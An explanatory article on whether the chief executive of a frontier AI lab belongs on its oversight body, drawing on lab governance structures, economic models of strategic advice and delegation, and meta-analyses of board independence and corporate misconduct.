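# Should the chief executive of a frontier AI lab sit on its oversight body?

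## Oversight bodies and the chief executive's place on them

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Microsoft and Meta run their own labs, and Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI. Each of these companies has at least one oversight body, a group with formal power to review, block or reverse management's decisions. This is usually the board of directors, but it can also be a committee of the board, the board of a nonprofit parent, or a trust. The chief executive officer (CEO), who runs the company from day to day, sits on some of these bodies but not others.

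It is an open question whether an oversight body works better with the CEO on it. Overseers learn much of what they know about the company from the CEO, but they must also be able to overrule or dismiss the CEO.

### Boards, chairs, committees, parents and trusts

Anthropic began its 2023 announcement of its trust with the basics of corporate governance. A board of directors selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the CEO, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them if they breach their fiduciary duties, which are the legal duties of care and loyalty.

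A board appoints and dismisses the CEO by vote, and a simple majority is normally enough. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the directors generally need not show that the CEO did anything wrong. A dismissed CEO does not automatically lose a seat on the board, because normally only shareholders can remove a director. Many CEOs' contracts therefore require them to resign from the board when the job ends.

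Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board of directors can replace senior executives, but that many directors serve part-time and rely on what management tells them. Economists call it an information asymmetry when management knows things that matter to a decision and its overseers do not.

The chair of a board runs its meetings, sets the agenda and usually acts as the link between the directors and management. A company has CEO duality if one person is both chair and CEO. Anthropic splits the roles between two executives. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, Dario Amodei is CEO and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is chair. A researcher who classified companies by duality alone would count Anthropic as having a separate chair, even though an executive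 runs its board meetings.

A committee is a smaller group of directors that handles part of the board's work for it, such as audit, pay or safety. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model release.

The SSC belongs to a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders to elect its board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the foundation holds only 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors, which gives it control. Many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, which led the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill to tell Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

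In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people's benefit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not run it. They influence it mainly through the directors they choose.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. PBC status does not add any overseers. Anthropic said in 2023 that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, and that it set up the trust to provide some of that accountability.

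### Insiders and independents

An inside director is a board member who is also an executive of the company. An independent director does not work for the company and has no material tie to its management, but can run another company. For example, Adam D'Angelo, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is the CEO of the question-and-answer site Quora.

Legal definitions of independence vary, as do the companies they cover. US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but they exempt controlled companies, in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors. Anthropic and SpaceX are controlled companies, and SpaceX stated in its listing document, the *S-1/A*, that it would rely on exemptions from some governance rules.

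A director can also pass the legal test and still be close to the CEO. In May 2026 Reuters reviewed the SpaceX board and found directors with ties to Tesla, Google, PayPal and venture firms that had financed several of Musk's businesses over two decades. How freely those directors would vote against Musk is a separate question from whether such ties are legally "material", and is much harder to measure.

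### Groups that report to the CEO

Labs also have internal safety and advisory groups that are not oversight bodies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines, before each release, whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Microsoft has had a committee called AETHER that advises its leadership on AI. The members of such groups are employees, and the CEO can accept or reject their advice. Heading such a group is an ordinary management role for a CEO and raises no question of oversight.

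Outside ethics boards that can only advise also fall short of the definition. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Axon, the maker of Tasers, which announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which was about the only way they could put pressure on the company. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but on posts on Facebook and Instagram, so it has no say in which AI models Meta releases.

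### Five degrees of presence

A CEO can chair an oversight body, sit on it as a voting member or non-voting observer, attend as a guest when invited, or not attend at all. A chair influences what the body discusses and for how long. A voting member doesn't control the agenda but receives the papers, joins the discussion and votes. A non-voting observer reads the same papers and hears the same discussion. At OpenAI, a member of the foundation's board observes the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, holds this non-voting role.

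A CEO who attends as an invited guest briefs the members, takes their questions and leaves before they deliberate. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes something close to this for its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which company leadership briefs on the safety tests of major models. A CEO who does not attend at all communicates with the members only through documents and other people.

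A CEO's degree of involvement can change during a meeting. Boards commonly hold an executive session, a part of the meeting with no executives in the room, so even a CEO with a full vote is absent for that part.

A CEO's vote may be the least important part of his seat on the board. Suppose that dismissing him requires a simple majority of all members, and that he always votes against it. If he is one of seven directors, four of the other six must vote to dismiss him. Without him, those six would still need four votes. If he is one of six directors, four of the other five must vote to dismiss him, but three would be enough if he had no seat. His vote therefore makes dismissal harder only when the number of other directors is odd. His presence can affect the result in either case, because he hears each doubt as it comes up and can answer it.

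Special rules can give one member's vote more weight. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed Anthropic's certificate of incorporation shortly before the listing and found that the CEO breaks ties on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. One of the trust's four seats was then vacant, which left three directors the trust had elected and three it had not, so a tie was a real possibility. The exception for conflicts would presumably stop Amodei from breaking a tie over his own job, but it is less clear that it would stop him in a dispute about a model.

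### Three powers

The bodies also differ in their powers. The most important here are deciding whether to release a model, choosing the body's own members, and dismissing the CEO.

The CEO makes the first decision on releases at both of the labs that have published the most detail. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety framework, the CEO or someone the company designates in his place decides whether a model is safe enough, and the SSC can then intervene. At Anthropic, the CEO and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. The one exception Sharma notes is that the board and the LTBT must both approve the risk report if the argument for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. The board's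 role in other cases is less definite. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

People can influence who sits on an oversight body without sitting on it themselves. The LTBT's trustees elect their successors, but Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. At SpaceX, Musk can decide the election of every director because he holds about 85% of the votes, a figure Fortune (2026) reported from the company's prospectus.

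The board of the company that employs the CEO normally has the power to dismiss him. A trust or parent company can do so indirectly, by replacing directors with new ones who vote to dismiss him. Musk's own votes elected the directors who could vote to dismiss him.

A single dispute can involve all three powers. Sharma imagines a launch for which the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity, while the safety team asks for more testing. Suppose a committee of five must decide within days. The CEO knows what the delay would cost, which tests the team has finished and which of the remaining ones could change anyone's mind. Without that information, the members may delay or approve the launch for no good reason, but the CEO who can provide it also wants the launch to go ahead.

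A month later, one of the five members steps down and the committee looks for a replacement. The CEO now has much less to offer, because members can interview candidates and read their records themselves, and he still has an interest in finding someone agreeable.

Then it turns out that the CEO let some customers use the model before the committee decided, and the members must consider whether he should keep his job. His account of events is essential evidence, but he can give it in an hour and leave. If he stays, the members must discuss his dismissal in front of him. It is consistent to want the CEO to take part in the launch decision, stay out of the search for a new member, and attend only part of the meeting about his job.

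### Where the chief executives sat in December 2026

The table lists the main oversight bodies at six companies. The entries for Altman's two board seats come from the lists of directors that OpenAI published when it restructured in October 2025. The entries for Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta come from the companies' 2025 proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before a vote.

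| Company | Oversight body | The CEO's place on it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board of the OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit parent) | Sam Altman: voting member, not chair | Board list, October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Board of the commercial company | Altman: voting member, not chair | Board list, October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Altman: not a member; company leadership briefs the committee | OpenAI, September 2024; Stokel-Walker, November 2026 |
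| Anthropic | Board of directors | Dario Amodei: voting member; the company's president is chair | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Board safety and risk committee | Unconfirmed | Sharma, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Amodei: absent; trustees are independent of management | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Board of Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's CEO: voting member, not chair. Demis Hassabis, the lab's CEO: absent | Proxy statement, 2025 |
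| Microsoft | Board of directors | Satya Nadella: chair | Proxy statement, 2025 |
| Meta | Board of directors | Mark Zuckerberg: chair | Proxy statement, 2025 |
| xAI | Board of SpaceX | Elon Musk: chair | Fortune, May 2026 |

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The SpaceX board therefore now oversees xAI.

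All six companies give their CEO at least a vote on the board that could dismiss him. In the table, only the SSC and the LTBT clearly exclude the CEO. The SSC can stop a release and the LTBT can change who sits on the board, but neither can dismiss the CEO by its own vote. Altman initially sat on the SSC, when it could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported his departure together with the committee's new power to delay launches.

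The question fits Google DeepMind awkwardly because Hassabis runs the lab but works for Alphabet, whose management can replace him without a board vote. Alphabet's directors oversee Pichai, the parent company's CEO, and AI models are one part of the very large business he is responsible for.

### The case for a seat and the case against

Those who want the CEO on the oversight body can argue that he has information it needs. He has heard which tests went badly, which repairs the engineers trust and which they doubt, and how a delay would affect the company's other plans. Part-time directors depend on management for most of this anyway, and a CEO who sits with them can correct a mistaken premise before they base a decision on it. His presence also saves time, which matters when a lab has days to decide on a release, or hours to decide whether to withdraw a model already in use. Supporters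 can also argue that membership makes him more accountable. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the CEO already has to sign off on releases. If he also takes part when the overseers discuss one, he cannot say afterwards that nobody told him of their doubts, or blame a bad decision on a committee that met without him.

Opponents reply that the body exists to review the CEO's decisions, so a CEO with a seat is judging his own work. They also worry that a head of safety may soften her briefing when the CEO is present, even if no one asks her to, because he sets her budget and can fire her. Directors who like the CEO, or want to keep their seats, may not pursue a question. A CEO who sits on the body for years also has a say in who joins it, and most of its members may eventually be people who arrived after he did and with his approval. Even a body without the CEO can start with members the company's leaders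 helped choose. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing Anthropic's first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

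## Formal models of boards that know less than the chief executive

Both sides of the debate over the CEO's seat are guessing what a CEO will tell people who can overrule him. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s using small mathematical models in which one party has information, another makes the decision, and their goals differ somewhat. None of the models was designed for AI labs, but their assumptions are explicit, so readers can check which ones would not hold for a lab.

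### Advice from someone who wants a different answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the model that most of the others build on. An expert learns a fact and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The expert can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it, a situation economists call cheap talk.

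Suppose a board must decide how widely to release a new AI system, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (release to everyone). The right answer is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and only the CEO knows it. The board's loss is the square of the distance between its decision and the right answer, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The CEO's loss is the square of the distance between the board's decision and his own preferred answer, which is always higher than the right one by a fixed amount b. The board knows this bias, b.

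If b is 0.1 and the board believed every report, a CEO who knew that the right answer was 0.5 would report 0.6. The board can foresee this, so it cannot take any exact figure at face value. Crawford and Sobel proved that a vaguer kind of report survives. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the published proof and repaired them. The theorem stands.)

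At b = 0.1 there are at most two intervals, and the boundary between them is 0.3. If the CEO reports "low", the board chooses 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, and if he reports "high", it chooses 0.65, the middle of the upper one. A CEO who knows the answer is 0.3 wants the board to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he has no reason to prefer either report. If the answer is below 0.3, he does better by reporting "low", and if it is above 0.3, he does better by reporting "high", so the board can believe him.

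In general, the number of intervals, N, can be any positive whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The board's average loss is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the loss if the intervals were equal in width, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes them unequal. At b = 0.1 and N = 2, the total is about 0.031. A board with no advice would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083, so even vague advice from a biased CEO removes more than half the loss. Once b reaches 0.25, N can only be 1 and the board can't believe anything the CEO reports.

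These figures are based on advice working as well as the model allows. The model always has another equilibrium, in which the CEO's reports are meaningless and the board ignores them, but economists usually disregard it.

### Letting the CEO decide

The board could instead leave the decision to the CEO. He would choose the right answer plus b every time, giving the board a loss of b². Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two arrangements and concluded that the decision-maker should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty.

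When the CEO's bias, b, is 0.1, the board loses 0.010 by delegating the decision to him, about a third of what it loses by deciding on his advice. The CEO's decisions are precise but always 0.1 too high, whereas the board's are right on average but imprecise, because his bias makes his reports vague. When the bias is small, the imprecision causes the larger loss.

At b = 0.3, the board instead does better by deciding itself. It can't believe anything the CEO reports, so it decides without his information and loses 0.083, but it would lose 0.090 by letting him decide. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289, the standard deviation of the right answer. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the board learns nothing from the CEO and should still let him decide.

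A board can also delegate within a limit. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, note that directors with no information of their own do best to delegate with an upper limit on what the insiders may choose. In the example, the best limit is 1 − b, which reduces the board's loss to b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.054, well below the loss under either full delegation or full control. The case for control at b = 0.3 therefore assumes that the board cannot set a limit in advance and keep to it. A lab's published safety framework is roughly such a limit, as long as the overseers do not waive it when the CEO asks.

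### A source of the board's own

Suppose the board also has an estimate from someone other than the CEO, such as an outside tester. The estimate's errors average zero and have a variance of 0.005, so it is typically off by about 0.07. A board that follows this estimate and ignores the CEO loses 0.005 on average.

| CEO's bias (b) | CEO decides | CEO decides, up to a limit of 1 − b | Board decides on CEO's advice | Board decides on its own source |
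|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 | 0.0050 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 | 0.0050 |

With an independent source of information, the board should decide for itself at b = 0.1. Its loss is then 0.005 lower than if it deferred to the CEO, whereas without the source it would have been 0.021 higher. The source makes deciding independently less harmful to the board, but not always by enough to justify it, and at b = 0.05 the CEO should still decide. For the board, relying on its source is better than full delegation only if the source's typical error is smaller than the CEO's bias.

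A poor independent source of information can leave the board worse off than having none. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model a signal of her own and found that the expert may then tell her less. He expects her signal to pull her decision back towards the truth, so exaggerating becomes safer for him. In her simplest example, the right answer is 0, ½ or 1 and the expert's bias is ⅓. Without a signal, he can credibly tell the decision-maker whether the answer is 0 or one of the two higher values, and her average loss is about 0.042. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, he can no longer credibly report anything, and her loss rises to 0.071.

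Moreno de Barreda calculated that, on the continuous scale with b = 0.05, a signal helps only if its typical error is below about 0.17. The expert also stops sharing information when the signal is very accurate, but by then the decision-maker hardly needs him. This objection doesn't affect the 0.005 in the table, which already assumes that the board learns nothing from the CEO. It does apply to a lab that buys its overseers a quick, shallow audit and expects the CEO to be as open as before.

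### Why a CEO might tell a strict board less

In the models so far, the CEO withholds information because he wants a different decision from the board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) adds a second motive. The CEO also values being in charge, and a better-informed board is more likely to take a decision away from him.

Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be, on a scale I from 0 to 1. The more independent directors are, the easier they find it to oppose the CEO. The CEO then learns which projects are available and decides whether to tell the board. If he does, the board can work out which project is best, which he doesn't know. The board chooses how hard to monitor, meaning the probability that it takes over the decision. If it doesn't, it advises the CEO and he decides. The CEO likes getting advice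 but dislikes losing control.

The probability of a takeover is I × b² if the CEO tells the board nothing. It rises to I × (b² + σ²) if he tells it what he knows, because an informed board has more to gain by stepping in. Here σ² is the uncertainty he would still have after hearing the board's advice. That advice is itself cheap talk, so σ² comes from the formula above. At b = 0.1, σ² is 0.031, so the probability of a takeover by a fully independent board rises from 1% to about 4%.

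The CEO values control at k, measured in the same units as the losses. He shares his information only if 1/12 − σ² is at least I × σ² × (k − σ²). The left side is what the board's advice is worth to him. The right side is the expected loss of control, less a small gain from the better decisions an informed board makes when it takes over. With b = 0.1 and k = 3, he tells the board everything if I is at most about 0.57 and nothing if it is higher.

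If k, the value the CEO places on control for its own sake, is below about 1.7, he would be open with even the strictest board. This threshold is about twenty times what he would lose from an uninformed decision, though the exact multiple depends on how Adams and Ferreira scaled the cost of monitoring and should not be taken literally. Only a CEO who cares a great deal about control would withhold information because the board is strict. Some founders of AI labs may well fit that description, but we cannot tell which ones from the model.

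For shareholders who foresee this, the best choice is one of three. They can appoint a fully independent board if the CEO will talk to it anyway. They can limit independence to the level at which he still talks. Or they can appoint a fully independent board and accept his silence, which can be best only if the board can often learn the facts without him. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence does not improve governance enough unless boards also get better access to information. The worked example is consistent with this, although it leaves out the CEO's love of control.

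Adams and Ferreira also considered splitting the board in two, as German companies do, with one board advising the CEO and the other monitoring him. The CEO is then open with his advisers, and the monitors can be fully independent without making him less open. Shareholders prefer this arrangement if the CEO values control highly enough. It works only if the advisers do not pass on what they hear, because otherwise he would treat the two boards as one. Adams and Ferreira extend the argument to audit committees, which they think should be fully independent.

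OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a little like the monitoring board, since Altman is not a member. But the committee is part of the foundation's board, where he does have a seat, so its members hear from him as fellow directors before reviewing his decisions in committee. Anthropic's trust is more separate, although its main power is to elect directors rather than to decide on releases.

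### What the CEO chooses to find out

Most of these models assume the CEO gets his information without effort, but in a lab he has a large say in which tests the staff run. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) let the expert decide what to learn when learning takes effort, and found that an expert who would withhold a finding does not look for it. Overseers could not solve this by demanding every document, because no document would contain the finding.

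Deimen and Szalay (2017) used the same idea to challenge Dessein's case for delegation. An expert who will make the decision himself learns whatever serves his own interest. If he must instead persuade a decision-maker, he expects her to discount self-serving advice, and in some cases this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to them both. The decision-maker then does better by keeping the decision and taking his advice than by delegating. In a lab, a CEO who has to convince a committee might commission tests that he would have skipped if the choice were his alone.

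Test results also differ from cheap talk because others can check them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models with an older approach in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If a board knows that the CEO has a test report, it can assume the worst possible result when he withholds it, so he has a reason to disclose anything better. He loses that reason if the board does not know that the test exists. Adams and Ferreira make a similar point about part-time directors, who may not know what information they need and so cannot punish the CEO for withholding it.

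### When insiders should have the last word

Harris and Raviv modeled the board as two groups, insiders and outsiders. In their model, the right decision is the sum of two numbers. Insiders learn one in the course of their work, and outsiders can learn the other, but only with effort. Insiders prefer a decision that is higher than the right one by an amount b. Whichever group controls the board can make the decision or delegate it to the other.

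Outsiders should generally have control if the insiders' fact and the outsiders' fact matter about equally, or if the insiders' bias is large compared with what either group knows. Insiders should have control if their fact matters far more. The case for insider control is clearest when the spread of the insiders' fact is more than six times that of the outsiders' fact and larger than the bias.

Outsiders who control a board can delegate a decision when the insiders know better, but once they have studied the matter they delegate too rarely. They may therefore do better to give up control. Harris and Raviv found cases in which profits would be higher if the outsiders had learned nothing, because they would then have left the decision to the insiders. This is another exception to the rule that more information helps a board, and it arises when the bias is small and the insiders' knowledge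 is especially valuable. Insider control can also make outsiders work harder to inform themselves, because insiders will not delegate to people who know nothing. Adding more outsiders makes each of them work less, because each relies on the others to do the reading.

Other executives on the board could also inform it. Harris and Raviv summarise a 2005 model by Raheja in which insiders reveal what they know in order to improve their chances of becoming the next CEO. When there are more insiders, they compete more for the job and so reveal more, but they also have more influence over which projects the company chooses. Outsiders can offset that influence, though a larger group of them finds it harder to coordinate.

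On a lone-insider board, where the CEO is the only executive, no rival has this incentive to speak up. Raheja's argument therefore supports a seat for a second executive more than a seat for the CEO. It also assumes that the second executive wants the CEO's job and could get it by impressing the outsiders. That is doubtful at a lab where the other executive is the CEO's sister, or where the CEO is a founder with no plans to leave.

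### Votes and vetoes

The decision whether to release a model is often a yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, showed that with such decisions, delegating to the CEO loses its advantage over asking for his advice. If the board has no information of its own and the CEO's bias is small, the board will follow his recommendation, so the result is the same as if he had decided himself.

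Suppose that one system in three is fit for release. The board gains 1 from releasing a fit system and loses 1 from releasing an unfit one. The CEO sees a test score on which fit systems tend to do better. Under the paper's simplest assumption about these scores, a CEO who shares the board's values would recommend one in nine unfit systems. A CEO who values releasing a fit system twice as highly as the board does would recommend one in four. The board would still do better by following this CEO's recommendations than by refusing every release, which is its only alternative. Refusing every release becomes better once the CEO values releasing a fit system more than four times as highly as the board does.

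Garfagnini and colleagues found that a board with its own evidence does best to hear the CEO's recommendation and then decide. This works better than letting the CEO decide unclear cases, as long as the CEO can send a more detailed message than "accept" or "reject". It also works better than requiring both to vote yes. Under that rule, the CEO's yes matters only when the board also votes yes, so the CEO can be less careful. A CEO who only advises has more reason to get the recommendation right, because it matters when the board's own evidence is inconclusive.

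This is the only result here directly about a CEO's vote, and it counts against giving him one. The evidence is limited, though, because the model has only two voters and requires them to agree, unlike a board where the CEO has one vote out of seven.

Some oversight bodies can block a decision but cannot make one. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves its holder worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) disputed this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. In his model, a veto can be better even when the conflict of interest is small, because it discourages the expert from proposing some poor projects.

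Mylovanov (2005) showed that if a decision-maker can choose in advance what happens after a veto, a veto can achieve anything she could achieve under other rules that don't involve paying the expert. For a safety committee, it therefore matters whether blocking a release means an indefinite halt, a release to a few customers or another month of tests. If the result is so drastic that the committee would never block a release, the CEO may not take its veto seriously.

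### How well the models fit a seat on an oversight body

The models address who makes decisions, which is a separate question from whether the CEO has a seat on the board. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the CEO already makes the first decision on a release. Dessein's result supports that arrangement if the CEO's bias is small, but it gives no reason to put him on the body that reviews his decision, since he could send that body the same message in a briefing. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the CEO is not a board member. Their "friendly" board is one whose members are reluctant to oppose him, which can be true whether or not he attends.

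A seat also lets the CEO hear what the other members think. In cheap-talk models, this does not help the other members. Moreno de Barreda cites a 2009 paper by Chen, who found that a decision-maker cannot learn more from an expert by first telling him what she knows. But nobody in these models misunderstands a test result or asks the wrong question. Real directors do both, and a CEO who hears them can correct their mistakes.

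The CEO's presence can also change what other people say, but none of these models includes a head of safety who softens her briefing because he is in the room. As a rough illustration from the worked example, if she is the board's independent source and his presence raises her typical error from 0.07 to more than 0.1, a board facing a bias of 0.1 would do better to let him decide.

The example also assumes that the board wants the right answer. Suppose instead that the directors lean the same way as the CEO, by 0.08 where he leans by 0.1, perhaps because they too hold shares. Their own source still has an error variance of 0.005, but their decisions now have an expected loss of 0.005 + 0.08², or about 0.011, which is slightly worse than leaving the matter to the CEO. Adams and Ferreira found that such directors give better advice, because they and the CEO distort less when they talk to each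 other, but that they also monitor him less often and choose worse projects when they take over.

Payments between the two sides may not help the public either. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, let the expert and the decision-maker pay each other, and found that they then choose the arrangement with the highest combined payoff for the two of them. People outside the company whom a release might harm have no part in that bargain.

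The models also assume that the board's decision takes effect. If the CEO can ignore it, or the staff and investors will not accept it, the board has in practice delegated the decision to the CEO, whatever its charter says. The board's loss is then b² again, however well informed it is.

Two other assumptions make delegation look safer than it may be. One is that the board knows the size of the bias. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average loss from delegating is 0.02, twice what it would be if b were known to be 0.1. Garfagnini and colleagues cite earlier work by Ottaviani in which uncertainty about the expert's bias makes taking his advice better than delegating. The other assumption is that mistakes in either direction are equally harmful. A CEO who favours release always errs towards releasing too widely, so b² understates the loss from delegating to him if the worst accidents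 come from releasing too widely.

Later sections cover tests of these predictions on real companies, which are difficult to carry out. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that a board's membership and its behaviour influence each other. If shareholders appoint friendly directors because the CEO would tell strict ones nothing, a simple comparison of companies with friendly and strict boards cannot separate the directors' effect from the reasons they were chosen.

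## Comparisons across companies: chair, independence and misconduct

Researchers have compared thousands of companies to see whether those with a chair who is not the chief executive, or with more independent directors, do better. Individual studies often disagree, so a meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate the average relationship, is a good starting point. Most of the studies measure profits or share prices, but a smaller group measures misconduct, which is closer to what an AI lab's overseers should prevent.

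### Profits, independence and the chair

In *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (1998), Dalton, Daily and colleagues pooled 54 studies of board composition (combined sample 40,160) and 31 studies of board leadership (combined sample 12,915). They found little evidence that either is systematically related to financial performance. That conclusion held after they allowed for company size, how each study measured performance and how board composition was defined.

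*A Meta-analysis of Board Leadership Structure and Financial Performance* (Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy, 2001) looked only at the chair. Across 22 samples and 5,751 companies, it found a statistically significant link between performance and having a chair independent of the CEO, though the link varied with the context of the study.

*A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026) pooled 139 studies covering 45,889 companies. It found some statistically significant correlations between board characteristics and financial performance, but the researchers judged these too small to matter. In a single sample of that many companies, a correlation of 0.02 would easily be statistically significant, yet it would account for only 0.04% of the variation in performance.

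Results outside the United States are similar. Van Essen, van Oosterhout and Carney (2011) pooled 86 studies from nine Asian countries and found very limited evidence of a direct link between boards and performance. *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions*, which covers 86 articles and 40 countries, found that the effect of board independence varies with where the company is and depends more on unwritten norms than on formal institutions.

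An average close to zero could mean that boards make no difference, or that they help some companies and hurt others. The meta-analyses cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts the second, because a strict board does well with a CEO who talks to it anyway and badly with one who stops talking to it. In *CEO Duality*, Krause, Semadeni and Cannella (2014) reviewed the research on combining the CEO and chair jobs and concluded that much about the practice's causes and consequences was still not understood.

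Even a clear result on duality would answer only part of the question, because these studies compare CEOs who chair the board with CEOs who normally still sit on it as voting members. To measure the effect of having a seat, researchers need companies whose CEOs are not on the board, and these are very rare in North America.

### Chief executives without a seat

In New Zealand, many listed companies have a CEO who is not on the board. *CEO Board Membership*, by Li and Roberts, covers 152 listed companies from 1997 to 2008, for a total of 956 company-years. The CEO was off the board in 28% of those company-years, and the share rose from 20% in 1997 to 42% in 2008.

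Companies with the CEO on the board earned an average return on assets of 8.3% a year, against 6.0% for the others. Once Li and Roberts allowed for size, debt, industry and year, the gap shrank to 1.25 percentage points and was not statistically significant. When they then corrected for certain kinds of company being more likely to seat their CEO, the estimate rose to about 2.6 points and was significant. They found no clear difference in return on equity or in stock-market returns. After New Zealand introduced a code of best practice in 2003, the advantage in return on assets fell by about half, and the relationship between having the CEO on the board and stock-market returns went from positive to negative.

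The published version of the paper is more favourable to giving the CEO a seat. Li and Roberts (2018) conclude that CEO membership improves performance, especially in complex companies. They suggest that this is because the CEO brings the board information it would otherwise lack.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a CEO should have a seat, and it favours giving them one. It fits the argument that overseers need what the CEO knows, and a frontier lab is complex. But the size of the benefit, and even whether there is one, depends on the statistical correction and the measure of performance. Li and Roberts also recorded only formal membership, so a CEO who attended every meeting as a guest would count as off the board. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the benefit a board could get from briefings by a CEO without a seat.

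New Zealand also provides rare evidence on CEOs who sit on a committee that judges them. In *CEO Presence on the Compensation Committee*, Boyle and Roberts (2012) studied CEO pay at listed companies there from 1997 to 2005. About a third of the CEOs sat on the committee that set executive pay.

| CEO's place | Company-years | Average pay (NZ$) | Average yearly pay growth | Pay growth after allowing for company performance |
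|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the board only | 186 | 535,000 | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| On the board and the pay committee | 157 | 389,000 | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Not on the board | 104 | 344,000 | 9.4% | 9.5% |

The pay of CEOs who sat on the pay committee grew about four percentage points a year more slowly than that of CEOs who sat only on the board, although one would expect committee members to benefit. The gap widened slightly when Boyle and Roberts counted as membership 19 cases in which the CEO attended the committee without being a member. They tested whether the CEOs had accepted lower pay in return for less risk, whether other features of the board were responsible, and whether companies that put the CEO on the committee were unusual in some way. None of these explained the gap.

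So a formal conflict of interest does not always lead to the expected abuse. But pay is easier to oversee than safety, because every member of a pay committee can see the figure they are approving, while members of a safety committee may not know which test results they have not seen.

### Misconduct

François Neville, Kris Byron, Corinne Post and Andrew Ward (2019) carried out the first meta-analysis of board independence and corporate misconduct. It covers 135 studies and almost 80,000 companies in more than 20 countries, according to White's *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct*, a summary from Lehigh University, where Post and Ward teach. Misconduct in the meta-analysis includes accounting fraud, breaches of regulation, price-fixing, conduct that leads to class-action lawsuits, and acts that are legal but that people consider morally wrong.

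Companies with more independent boards had less misconduct, and so did those that separated the jobs of CEO and chair. Lower misconduct was most strongly linked to the independence of the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting and, often, compliance and risk. That link held in every country studied, but the other two were weaker where corruption was widely accepted.

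White reports that the link between independence and misconduct was about twice as large as the one other researchers had found between independence and financial performance. The link with performance is close to zero, so the link with misconduct may still be small. The ranking of the two links is more informative than their size. It suggests that keeping management off a committee with a defined checking job does more than adding independent directors to the whole board, which supports OpenAI's decision to leave Altman off its Safety and Security Committee.

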